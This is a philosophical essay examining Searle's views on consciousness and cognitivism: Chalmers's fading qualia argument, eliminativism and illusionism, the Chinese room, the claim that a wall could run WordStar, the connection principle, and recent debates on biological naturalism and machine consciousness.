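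Searle thinks it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons, but he needs only the claim that none of these stories is contradictory. If the patient can behave normally without consciousness, behaviour is not sufficient for consciousness, and if he can be conscious while paralysed, behaviour is not necessary for it either. Some people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, are in fact completely paralysed but fully conscious. To show that behaviour is not sufficient, Searle also imagines factory robots that are conscious and miserable. Their designers set out to build unconscious replacements that do the same work equally well, and he sees nothing incoherent in the project.

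Searle also concludes that functional role is irrelevant to the existence of conscious states, but the case of the paralysed patient does not support this. The patient's thoughts no longer move his body, but they still cause other thoughts, and functionalists had included relations among inner states partly to handle such cases. Only the case in which the patient's consciousness fades threatens functionalism, and only if the chips copy the brain's internal causal organisation as well as its inputs and outputs.

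David Chalmers, a property dualist, uses the gradual replacement of neurons to argue for almost the opposite conclusion. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he defends the principle that any two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same kind of experiences. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

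Chalmers starts by supposing that the principle is false, so that a silicon copy of him has his organisation but no experience. Engineers could turn him into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does exactly what the neuron did. If his experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron could switch all of it on or off, and no known law of nature has a jump like that. So his experience would have to fade gradually. He imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his throbbing headache, but he sees only a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest of twinges. Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he thinks the experience probably would not fade,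 in which case the silicon copy is conscious.

Unlike Joe, Searle's patient knows that he is going blind. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could produce this new belief or the accompanying horror. The patient's remaining neurons are doing what they did before, and Searle would not say that the chips produce the belief. This is a serious problem for Searle because he holds that neural processes cause every mental state. He would have to say that the same neurons, firing in the same way, cause a different belief when their neighbours are made of silicon.

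Chalmers included the argument in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), which Searle (1997) reviewed in *Consciousness & the Philosophers*. Searle objected that Chalmers had assumed what he needed to prove. He asked readers to imagine a robot that behaved as if it were conscious but lacked any structure capable of causing consciousness, and he said that nothing in the argument ruled out such a robot. Searle made the objection more precise in a later exchange, *Consciousness and the Philosophers* (Chalmers and Searle, 1997). Chalmers says that a subject could never notice the change, but "notice" can mean either a conscious state or the process that produces reports. Copying the organisation preserves the reports, but the two disagree about whether it also preserves conscious noticing.

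In a further reply posted online, Chalmers insisted that he had argued for the link, not just assumed it. He argued that without it, some bizarre and arbitrary law would have to connect physical states with beliefs. Chalmers does need the premise that a rational being's judgements match its experiences, and someone who thinks that consciousness depends on biology need not accept it for a brain that is half silicon. But Searle never says what would determine the patient's beliefs instead. He also claimed that paralysed Guillain-Barré patients have the same functional organisation as unconscious people, since both lie still. Chalmers rightly answered that very different things are going on inside their heads.

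More recent critics have found better ways to resist the argument. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Block's objection that Joe is not functioning normally, because the processes by which he examines his own experience are misfiring. Mogensen's own solution relies on vagueness. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear whether it is still a pattern of brain activity, just as it becomes unclear whether a shrinking pile of sand is still a heap. There would be no definite answer to whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, but he would definitely not have a faded one. So his experience would neither fade nor suddenly disappear. A biological naturalist could find this attractive, but to accept it Searle would have to withdraw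 his remark in chapter 4 that consciousness is like a switch, either on or off.

Searle and Chalmers disagree largely because they ask about different kinds of possibility. Chalmers accepts that a functional copy without experience may be logically possible, and that this would refute anyone who says that an experience just is a functional state. But his principle concerns what would happen under the actual laws of nature, and imagining a case cannot settle that, just as imagining a world without relativity does not refute Einstein. Searle's cases therefore work best against philosophers who define mental states by their causes and effects. They are weaker against a functionalist who regards the connection between function and experience as a discovery, like the composition of water. Such a functionalist can borrow Searle's own answer to Nagel and say that we can imagine the right organisation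 without pain only because we know too little about the brain.

### Do beliefs and desires exist?

Behaviourists and functionalists at least kept the word "belief", but eliminative materialists expect science to abandon it. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Churchland argued that people understand one another through a shared theory, which he called folk psychology. It consists of commonsense laws that link outward circumstances, inner states and behaviour, such as the law that anyone who fears something wants it not to happen. If folk psychology is a theory, then beliefs and desires are things it postulates, and if it is false, nobody has a reason to believe in them. Chemists likewise stopped believing in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, when the theory of combustion that needed it failed. Churchland expected neuroscientists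 to explain behaviour in terms that would not match "belief" and "desire" even roughly, so that folk psychology could not be smoothly reduced to neuroscience.

Searle points out that it is odd for identity theorists to have denied that there were separate mental phenomena because kinds of mental state matched kinds of brain state, and for eliminativists to have later denied it because the kinds did not match.

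Searle first answers with a parallel argument. Physicists have an excellent theory of the material that makes up split-level ranch houses, tennis rackets and golf clubs, and it does not use any of these categories, yet nobody infers that ranch houses do not exist. Searle is right that a failure of reduction does not show that something is unreal. But Churchland had further premises. He argued that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness, and that it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. The parallel does not answer these objections, because nobody raises them against the theory of ranch houses. Searle replies elsewhere in the chapter that folk theories have to be mostly true where survival is at stake, though sailors navigated well for centuries while believing that the stars circled the earth.

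Searle's second answer is that people experience their desires rather than postulate them. He describes driving through the desert without air conditioning, wanting a cold beer so badly that he could scream. He feels this desire and does not infer it from his behaviour. Churchland responds that introspection also depends on theory. People learn to describe their inner states in the vocabulary of folk psychology, and their certainty that they have beliefs and desires may be as misplaced as the certainty of ancient observers who thought they could see the heavens turn.

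This response works better for beliefs than for thirst. The thirsty driver feels something even if "desire" is a poor name for it, just as ancient astronomers saw something in the sky even though they were wrong about why the stars seemed to move. But the belief that the sun is 94 million miles away, one of Searle's own examples, need not feel like anything. Searle accepts that most of a person's beliefs are unconscious at any given moment, so he cannot establish that they exist just by pointing to experience.

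Third, Searle argues that many principles of folk psychology are partly definitions. By definition, beliefs can be true or false, much as a touchdown in American football counts for six points, and no researcher could discover that touchdowns really count for 5.999999999. He argues that other supposed laws are false only because eliminativists have stated them badly. Churchland, for example, proposed that, barring confusion or distraction, anyone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, also believes q. If that were so, Searle says, proving a theorem would be no harder than examining one's beliefs. The point about definitions is sound, but it doesn't show that beliefs exist, since witches by definition have magical powers and there are no witches. Searle raises this example himself and answers that we experience conscious desires and pains, whereas nobody has that kind of evidence for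 witches, so his third answer depends on his second.

Illusionists, such as the British philosopher Keith Frankish, are more radical opponents who challenge the appeal to experience directly. They hold that experiences seem to have private, felt qualities but do not really have them. They need not deny that beliefs and desires exist, so they are not eliminativists in Churchland's sense. They also accept that people in pain are in a state that they hate and want to end, but deny that this state has the special feel that introspection attributes to it. In their view, introspection misrepresents what happens in the brain, and scientists should explain why.

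Searle answers that in consciousness the appearance is the reality, so an illusion of pain would itself hurt. Illusionists reply that for something to *seem* painful is for the brain to represent it in a certain way, and that this representation need not have any felt quality. Galen Strawson and Daniel Dennett disagreed over the same question in a published exchange. Strawson argued that consciousness in the sense Dennett rejects is exactly what a philosopher's zombie lacks. A zombie behaves just like a person but feels no pain when somebody shoots its arm off.

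Neither side has an argument that starts from premises the other accepts. Searle assumes that seeming is itself a felt state, and illusionists assume that it is not. He admits in chapter 1 that he does not know how to argue with somebody who denies consciousness from the start, and wonders whether he should pinch them. Illusionists have the harder task, because they ask people to give up something that seems more certain than any theory of introspection. They also have yet to explain in detail how people without felt qualities could become so convinced that they have them. If they could explain that conviction fully, Searle would need a reason besides the conviction itself to think it was true.

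## Why does Searle reject cognitivism, and could a machine be conscious on his view?

Many functionalists took the computer as their model of how a physical thing could have mental states. Their slogan was that the mind is to the brain as a program is to the hardware. At the start of chapter 9, Searle distinguishes three views behind this slogan. Strong AI is the view that running the right program is sufficient for having a mind. Weak AI is the view that computers can simulate what the brain does. Cognitivism is the view that the brain is a digital computer and that mental processes are computations. Searle rejects Strong AI. He accepts Weak AI because a computer can simulate anything we can describe precisely as a series of steps, including the weather and the New York stock market. He devotes the chapter to cognitivism, which someone can hold without accepting Strong AI by saying that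 the brain works by computing but that something else gives the computations their meaning.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argues against Strong AI by imagining himself in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, a language he does not know. He follows rules in English for which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. To people outside, his answers look like those of a Chinese speaker, yet he understands none of them. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program cannot be sufficient for understanding. A program consists of syntax, rules for handling symbols by their form. Understanding requires semantics, a grasp of what the symbols mean, and syntax alone does not supply it.

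According to the systems reply, a popular answer to Searle, the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rulebook and papers does. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules and leave the room, and he would still understand no Chinese. In *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese speaker whose neurotransmitters have stopped working. A tiny demon runs between her neurons and carries the signals just as the transmitters did. She still understands Chinese, whether or not the demon does. The example shows that a whole system can have understanding that one of its parts lacks, but not that the man's memorised system understands Chinese. As Loginov and colleagues acknowledge, the woman still perceives, remembers and acts in the world, while the man's Chinese is connected to the world only through symbols.

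Loginov and colleagues also doubt that anything so isolated could keep up an unrestricted conversation. They argue that a system that could would need enough contact with the practical side of language that we could no longer be sure it understood nothing. They apply the same reasoning to a version of the room based on large language models. But Searle grants that the room answers fluently and denies that fluency is sufficient for understanding, so better performance by AI systems neither refutes nor confirms his argument.

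### The wall that runs WordStar

Ten years later Searle decided that he had conceded too much in the Chinese room argument by assuming that a computer really has a syntax. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle (1990) denied that syntax is a physical feature of anything. Chapter 9 is a revised version of the address.

Searle begins with the mathematician Alan Turing, who described a machine that reads and rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape by following a program. A home computer physically contains voltages rather than 0s and 1s, and engineers decide that four volts, say, will count as 1 and seven volts as 0. Block had pointed out that a computer's switches could also be made of cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested trained pigeons. Cognitivists liked these examples because they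 show that one program can run on very different materials, but Searle thinks the examples should have worried them. People can make carburettors out of brass or steel but not out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, whereas a computer, on this definition, needs only states that somebody could treat as 0s and 1s.

Searle argues that if a system runs a program whenever some pattern in it has the program's form, almost anything is a computer. The molecules in the wall behind him move in so many ways that some pattern among them has the same form as WordStar, a word-processing program of the time. The wall would therefore be running WordStar, and a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. The brain would then be a computer too, but calling it one would explain nothing about how it works.

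Preston points out that Searle had a second argument, which he considered more fundamental than the one about the wall. It relies on the difference between intrinsic and observer-relative features. An object's mass is intrinsic because the object would keep it if everybody died, while being a bathtub is observer-relative because it depends on people using the object for baths. Searle considers computation observer-relative. Explorers might find rocks shaped like chairs, but the rocks would not function as chairs until somebody used them that way. Likewise, neuroscientists might find a pattern in the brain that matches the steps of a program, but it would be a computation only under somebody's interpretation. The exception is a person consciously working through a calculation, such as a long division. Searle therefore concludes that the question of whether the brain is a digital computer has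 no clear sense, rather than that the answer is no.

### What it takes to run a program

Searle conceded in advance that a better definition of computation might exclude the wall. In the address, he called this "probably possible". In the book, he dropped the "probably" and added that a proper definition would require a causal structure that supports counterfactuals (claims about what would happen in other circumstances).

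Chalmers has developed a definition of this kind. Suppose that a program includes the rule that a machine in state A goes into state B when it receives input I. A physical system runs the program only if some mapping, f, from its physical states to the program's states makes the following true, and makes the matching claim true for every other rule:

If the system were in a physical state p with f(p) = A and received input I, it would go into a physical state q with f(q) = B.

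The wall fails this test. Somebody could match the states its molecules passed through yesterday, one by one, to the steps WordStar goes through when a user types "cat". But the program also determines what would have happened if the user had typed "dog", and the matching gives no reason to think the wall would have behaved accordingly. Chalmers also requires the components of a complex state to correspond to separate parts of the system, which makes accidental matches even harder.

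Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, reaches a similar result with his mechanistic account. He holds that a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to transform its states according to a rule that depends on differences among the states, not on what they are made of. A laptop has this function and a wall does not. Neither philosopher's definition requires anyone to interpret the states.

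Searle says that such restrictions miss his deeper point, because a physical state is computational only relative to a role that someone assigns to it. This objection seems to be about the word "computation". Whether a system meets Chalmers's condition depends on what the system would do, not on whether anyone observes it. Searle may refuse to call this computation, but cognitivists can then claim that the brain has this sort of causal organisation, and experiments could show that they are wrong. Piccinini's account is more open to Searle's objection, since Searle says in chapter 10 that we attribute functions to the brain relative to our interests. But Searle also says that hearts intrinsically pump blood, and a cognitivist could try to treat computing the same way.

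Searle has a better answer that does not depend on the definition. He argues that even if the brain has a pattern with all the right causal connections, finding it would not explain how the brain produces conscious experience. A computer model of vision might take in data about an approaching car and print a statement that a car is coming, whereas in a person, light striking the retina sets off chemical reactions that end in the experience of seeing the car. This argument is a serious objection to explaining consciousness by computation alone, but it has less force against a psychologist who wants to know how people judge the car's distance.

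### Who reads the brain's symbols?

Searle also accuses cognitivists of assuming a homunculus, a little man inside the head who interprets what the brain produces. The vision scientist David Marr described seeing as a process that turns a two-dimensional image on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the world. Searle asks who reads that description, since the brain, unlike an ordinary computer, has no user to interpret its output.

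Dennett proposed replacing the clever homunculus with a series of stupider ones. For example, a computer multiplies six by eight by adding six to itself seven times. It adds by converting the numbers into binary, and handles binary through steps as simple as printing a 0 or erasing a 1. At the lowest level there are only switches, which need no intelligence. Searle replies that someone still has to treat the positions of a switch as 0 and 1. Otherwise, he thinks, we might as well say that a nail computes how far to travel into the wood from the force of the hammer.

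Dennett's answer removes the need for intelligence at the bottom level, and Chalmers's definition removes the need for an interpreter. The later stages of the visual system only have to respond to differences in the earlier stages, as a thermostat's switch responds to its thermometer, so they do not have to read a description. The nail is a poor comparison because it has no series of internal states corresponding to the steps of a calculation.

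Searle's next argument is that programs as such have no causal powers, so they cannot explain what the brain does. The hardware does all the work, and the 0s and 1s exist only for an observer. He admits that people often cite programs as causes. They say, for example, that pressing a key had a certain effect because the machine was running one text editor and not another. He thinks that these explanations depend on the programmer's intentions, and nobody programmed the brain. He adds that a word processor simulates a typewriter, yet nobody concludes that typewriters work by running word processors. (His aside that it does so better than any AI program simulates the brain concerns the software of 1992, and the argument does not need it.)

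He also cites a classic 1959 study of the frog's visual system, which described nerve fibres and their responses. Nobody objected that the study failed to identify which program the frog was running. But it called some of the fibres "sustained contrast detectors", because they keep firing after a sharp edge of any shape moves into view and stops. That name describes the fibres partly by the information they carry, so the example is weaker evidence against cognitivism than Searle supposes.

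The argument from causal powers also conflicts with Searle's answer to Kim, where he counted consciousness and a piston's solidity as real causes, although neither adds any powers to those of its parts. A program running on hardware could be a cause in the same way. To deny this, Searle has to say that the program, unlike solidity, is not a real feature of the system, which requires his earlier claim that computation is observer-relative.

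### Unconscious rules

Cognitive scientists often say that the brain follows rules that nobody is aware of. Searle objects to these rules on the basis of the connection principle from chapter 7, according to which a state counts as an unconscious mental state only if it could in principle become conscious.

Searle starts by distinguishing real intentionality from behaviour that merely resembles it. A thirsty person really wants water, whereas a gardener who calls his lawn thirsty is speaking figuratively. If we ignored the difference, Searle says, we would have to allow that a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth. He counts unconscious beliefs as real intentionality, since a man in dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. The fatty sheaths around the man's nerve fibres are also unconscious, but nobody thinks they are mental, so something must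 distinguish the belief from the sheaths.

Searle finds the difference in what he calls aspectual shape. People always think of a thing in some particular way. A man can want water without wanting H2O, although water is H2O, because he may not think of it as H2O. Nobody can tell from his behaviour which he wants, since anything he does to get one also gets him the other. Asking him does not help, because the same question arises about what he means by "water" and "H2O". Nor is the answer stated in a description of his neurons, though a scientist who knew the right laws might infer it. Yet while the man is completely unconscious, the only thing happening in his brain is the activity of neurons. Searle concludes that an unconscious desire can be a desire for water, thought of as water, only because the neurons can cause a conscious desire of that kind. He compares the unconscious desire to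 a bottle of poison, which is poisonous even on the shelf because it can poison someone.

Searle still counts a mental state as mental if repression or brain damage keeps it from ever becoming conscious. But he considers a process that could not become conscious even in principle to be just a process in the brain. His main example in chapter 10 is the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal horizontal lines lie between two converging ones and the upper line looks longer. Some psychologists say the viewer unconsciously infers from the converging lines that the upper line is farther away, and then that it must be larger because it takes up as much of the retina as the lower one. Searle denies that anybody makes these inferences. He thinks psychologists are treating the brain as people once treated plants, when they said that a plant turns to the sun because it wants to survive.

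In linguistics, Chomsky held that children learn grammar with the help of an innate mechanism. As Nagel noted in The New York Review of Books, Searle's principle requires him to deny that this mechanism contains unconscious mental rules, since a child could never become conscious of them.

The argument depends largely on what "in principle" means. In a version published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1990, Searle considered people whose brains have the same configuration as ours when we want water, but who are built so that they never become aware of the desire. He answered that their desire is still accessible to consciousness in principle, because that configuration can cause a conscious desire and something is blocking it.

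One commentator objected that this answer leaves the principle unable to exclude anything. Many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". They seem to follow a rule that drops it in words formed from verbs that end in "ng". If they are told that "to bling" means to look under tables, they call a person who does this a "blinger", with no hard "g". They are not aware of applying any rule. Suppose other people had the same brain state and *were* aware of applying it. By Searle's reasoning, the rule would be accessible in principle to everyone, and most of us would just have a blockage. A cognitivist could tell this story about any unconscious rule. Searle might reply that only the abilities of brains built like ours count, but that would imply that the people in his own example do not want water.

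Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's only argument is that he cannot think of anything else that would separate real intentionality from the fake kind. This is a little harsh, given what he says about water and H2O, but he does move quickly from the puzzle to his own solution. Cognitivists have another solution. Fodor had long argued that people think in an inner "language of thought", and a brain using such a language could have one symbol for water and another for H2O. Searle would answer that nothing is a symbol unless somebody uses it as one. So his case against unconscious rules also depends on the disputed claim that syntax is observer-relative.

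### What a conscious machine would need

Searle allows that things other than animals could be conscious. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) says that human beings are biological machines, and that for all we know someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. In chapter 4 of *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he points out that scientists have reproduced photosynthesis artificially and asks why they could not do the same with consciousness. He also thinks that consciousness may have evolved on other planets, perhaps in creatures without carbon.

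Searle thinks a machine could be conscious, but only if it duplicated whichever of the brain's causal powers are sufficient to produce consciousness. It need not copy the rest of the brain, just as an aeroplane can fly without feathers but must overcome gravity as a bird does. Searle doubts that silicon would have these powers, as he had said when he imagined replacing a brain with chips, but his doubt is empirical. He suspects that consciousness depends on specific chemistry at least as much as digestion does.

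On Searle's view, a machine could be conscious only if it had the brain's power to cause consciousness. He says this follows trivially from the fact that brains cause consciousness, so it does not help anyone decide whether a given machine is conscious. Chips might well have the relevant powers if these lie in the signals between neurons, but might not if they lie in the chemistry inside the cells. Searle rules out only the inference that a machine has a mind because it runs a certain program. Even a perfect simulation of a brain would not make a computer conscious, any more than a simulation of digestion would digest a meal. The computer's hardware might still have the right powers, but they would not depend on how anyone interpreted its states.

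### Biological naturalism in 2026

In the current debate, "biological naturalism" often refers to a stronger claim, that consciousness requires some biological property that ordinary computers cannot have. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (The Splintered Mind, 2026) that defenders of this kind of argument against conscious AI have to show both that standard AI systems cannot have the property and that nothing can be conscious without it.

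The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed autopoiesis in a September 2026 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. An autopoietic system continually regenerates its own material parts and maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings, as a living cell does. Schwitzgebel doubts that this excludes machines. He imagines a solar-powered robot that checks itself for defects, orders new components and installs them. Seth replies that the robot depends on ready-made parts, and that one that made its own parts from generic materials would be much closer to a living thing than any existing robot. Schwitzgebel answers that people also depend on ready-made parts, such as the vitamins and amino acids their bodies cannot produce. He suggests that being biological is a matter of degree and that some future machines may be "semi-biological".

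This exchange concerns the first premise, and the second is harder to defend. Seth appeals to the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors, and to a related principle about how living things maintain themselves. Schwitzgebel considers both highly speculative. Even if living things maintain themselves in this way, that would not show that systems that don't are incapable of having experiences.

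The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested that metabolism might be necessary for consciousness. He points in particular to the spontaneous motion of molecules in living cells, and a solar-powered computer has nothing like it. After the post appeared on The Splintered Mind, he explained that his 2016 paper was meant to identify what in animals might help us understand consciousness. Three commentators on Seth's article, Cao, Gottlieb and Moore, propose instead that a conscious system must evaluate things for itself and integrate these evaluations. Schwitzgebel thinks a sophisticated robot might do this too, and he sees no proof that consciousness requires valuing things as well as registering them.

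Searle never named a property of this sort, so these objections do not apply to him, but he also has less to say about actual machines. If Seth is right, we have reason to think that today's computers are not conscious, whereas Searle argues only that their programs do not prove that they are. The two may be closer on what is possible, since Loginov and colleagues describe Seth as holding that consciousness could exist in several materials, though not in just any, which is much what Searle expected.

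Schilling and Krauss (2026) reject the whole approach. In *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, they argue that no empirical evidence shows any biological process to be uniquely necessary for consciousness. They point out that mammals, birds and cephalopods evolved complex cognition separately, with very different nervous systems, and that people with artificial sensory implants show no sign of disrupted experience. Neither fact is much evidence about computers, because all those animals have living neurons, and an implant that feeds signals to the brain does not replace whatever in the brain produces experience. Schilling and Krauss are right that nobody has shown life to be necessary. But every creature that scientists confidently regard as conscious is alive, so scientists would lack this evidence whether or not consciousness requires life.
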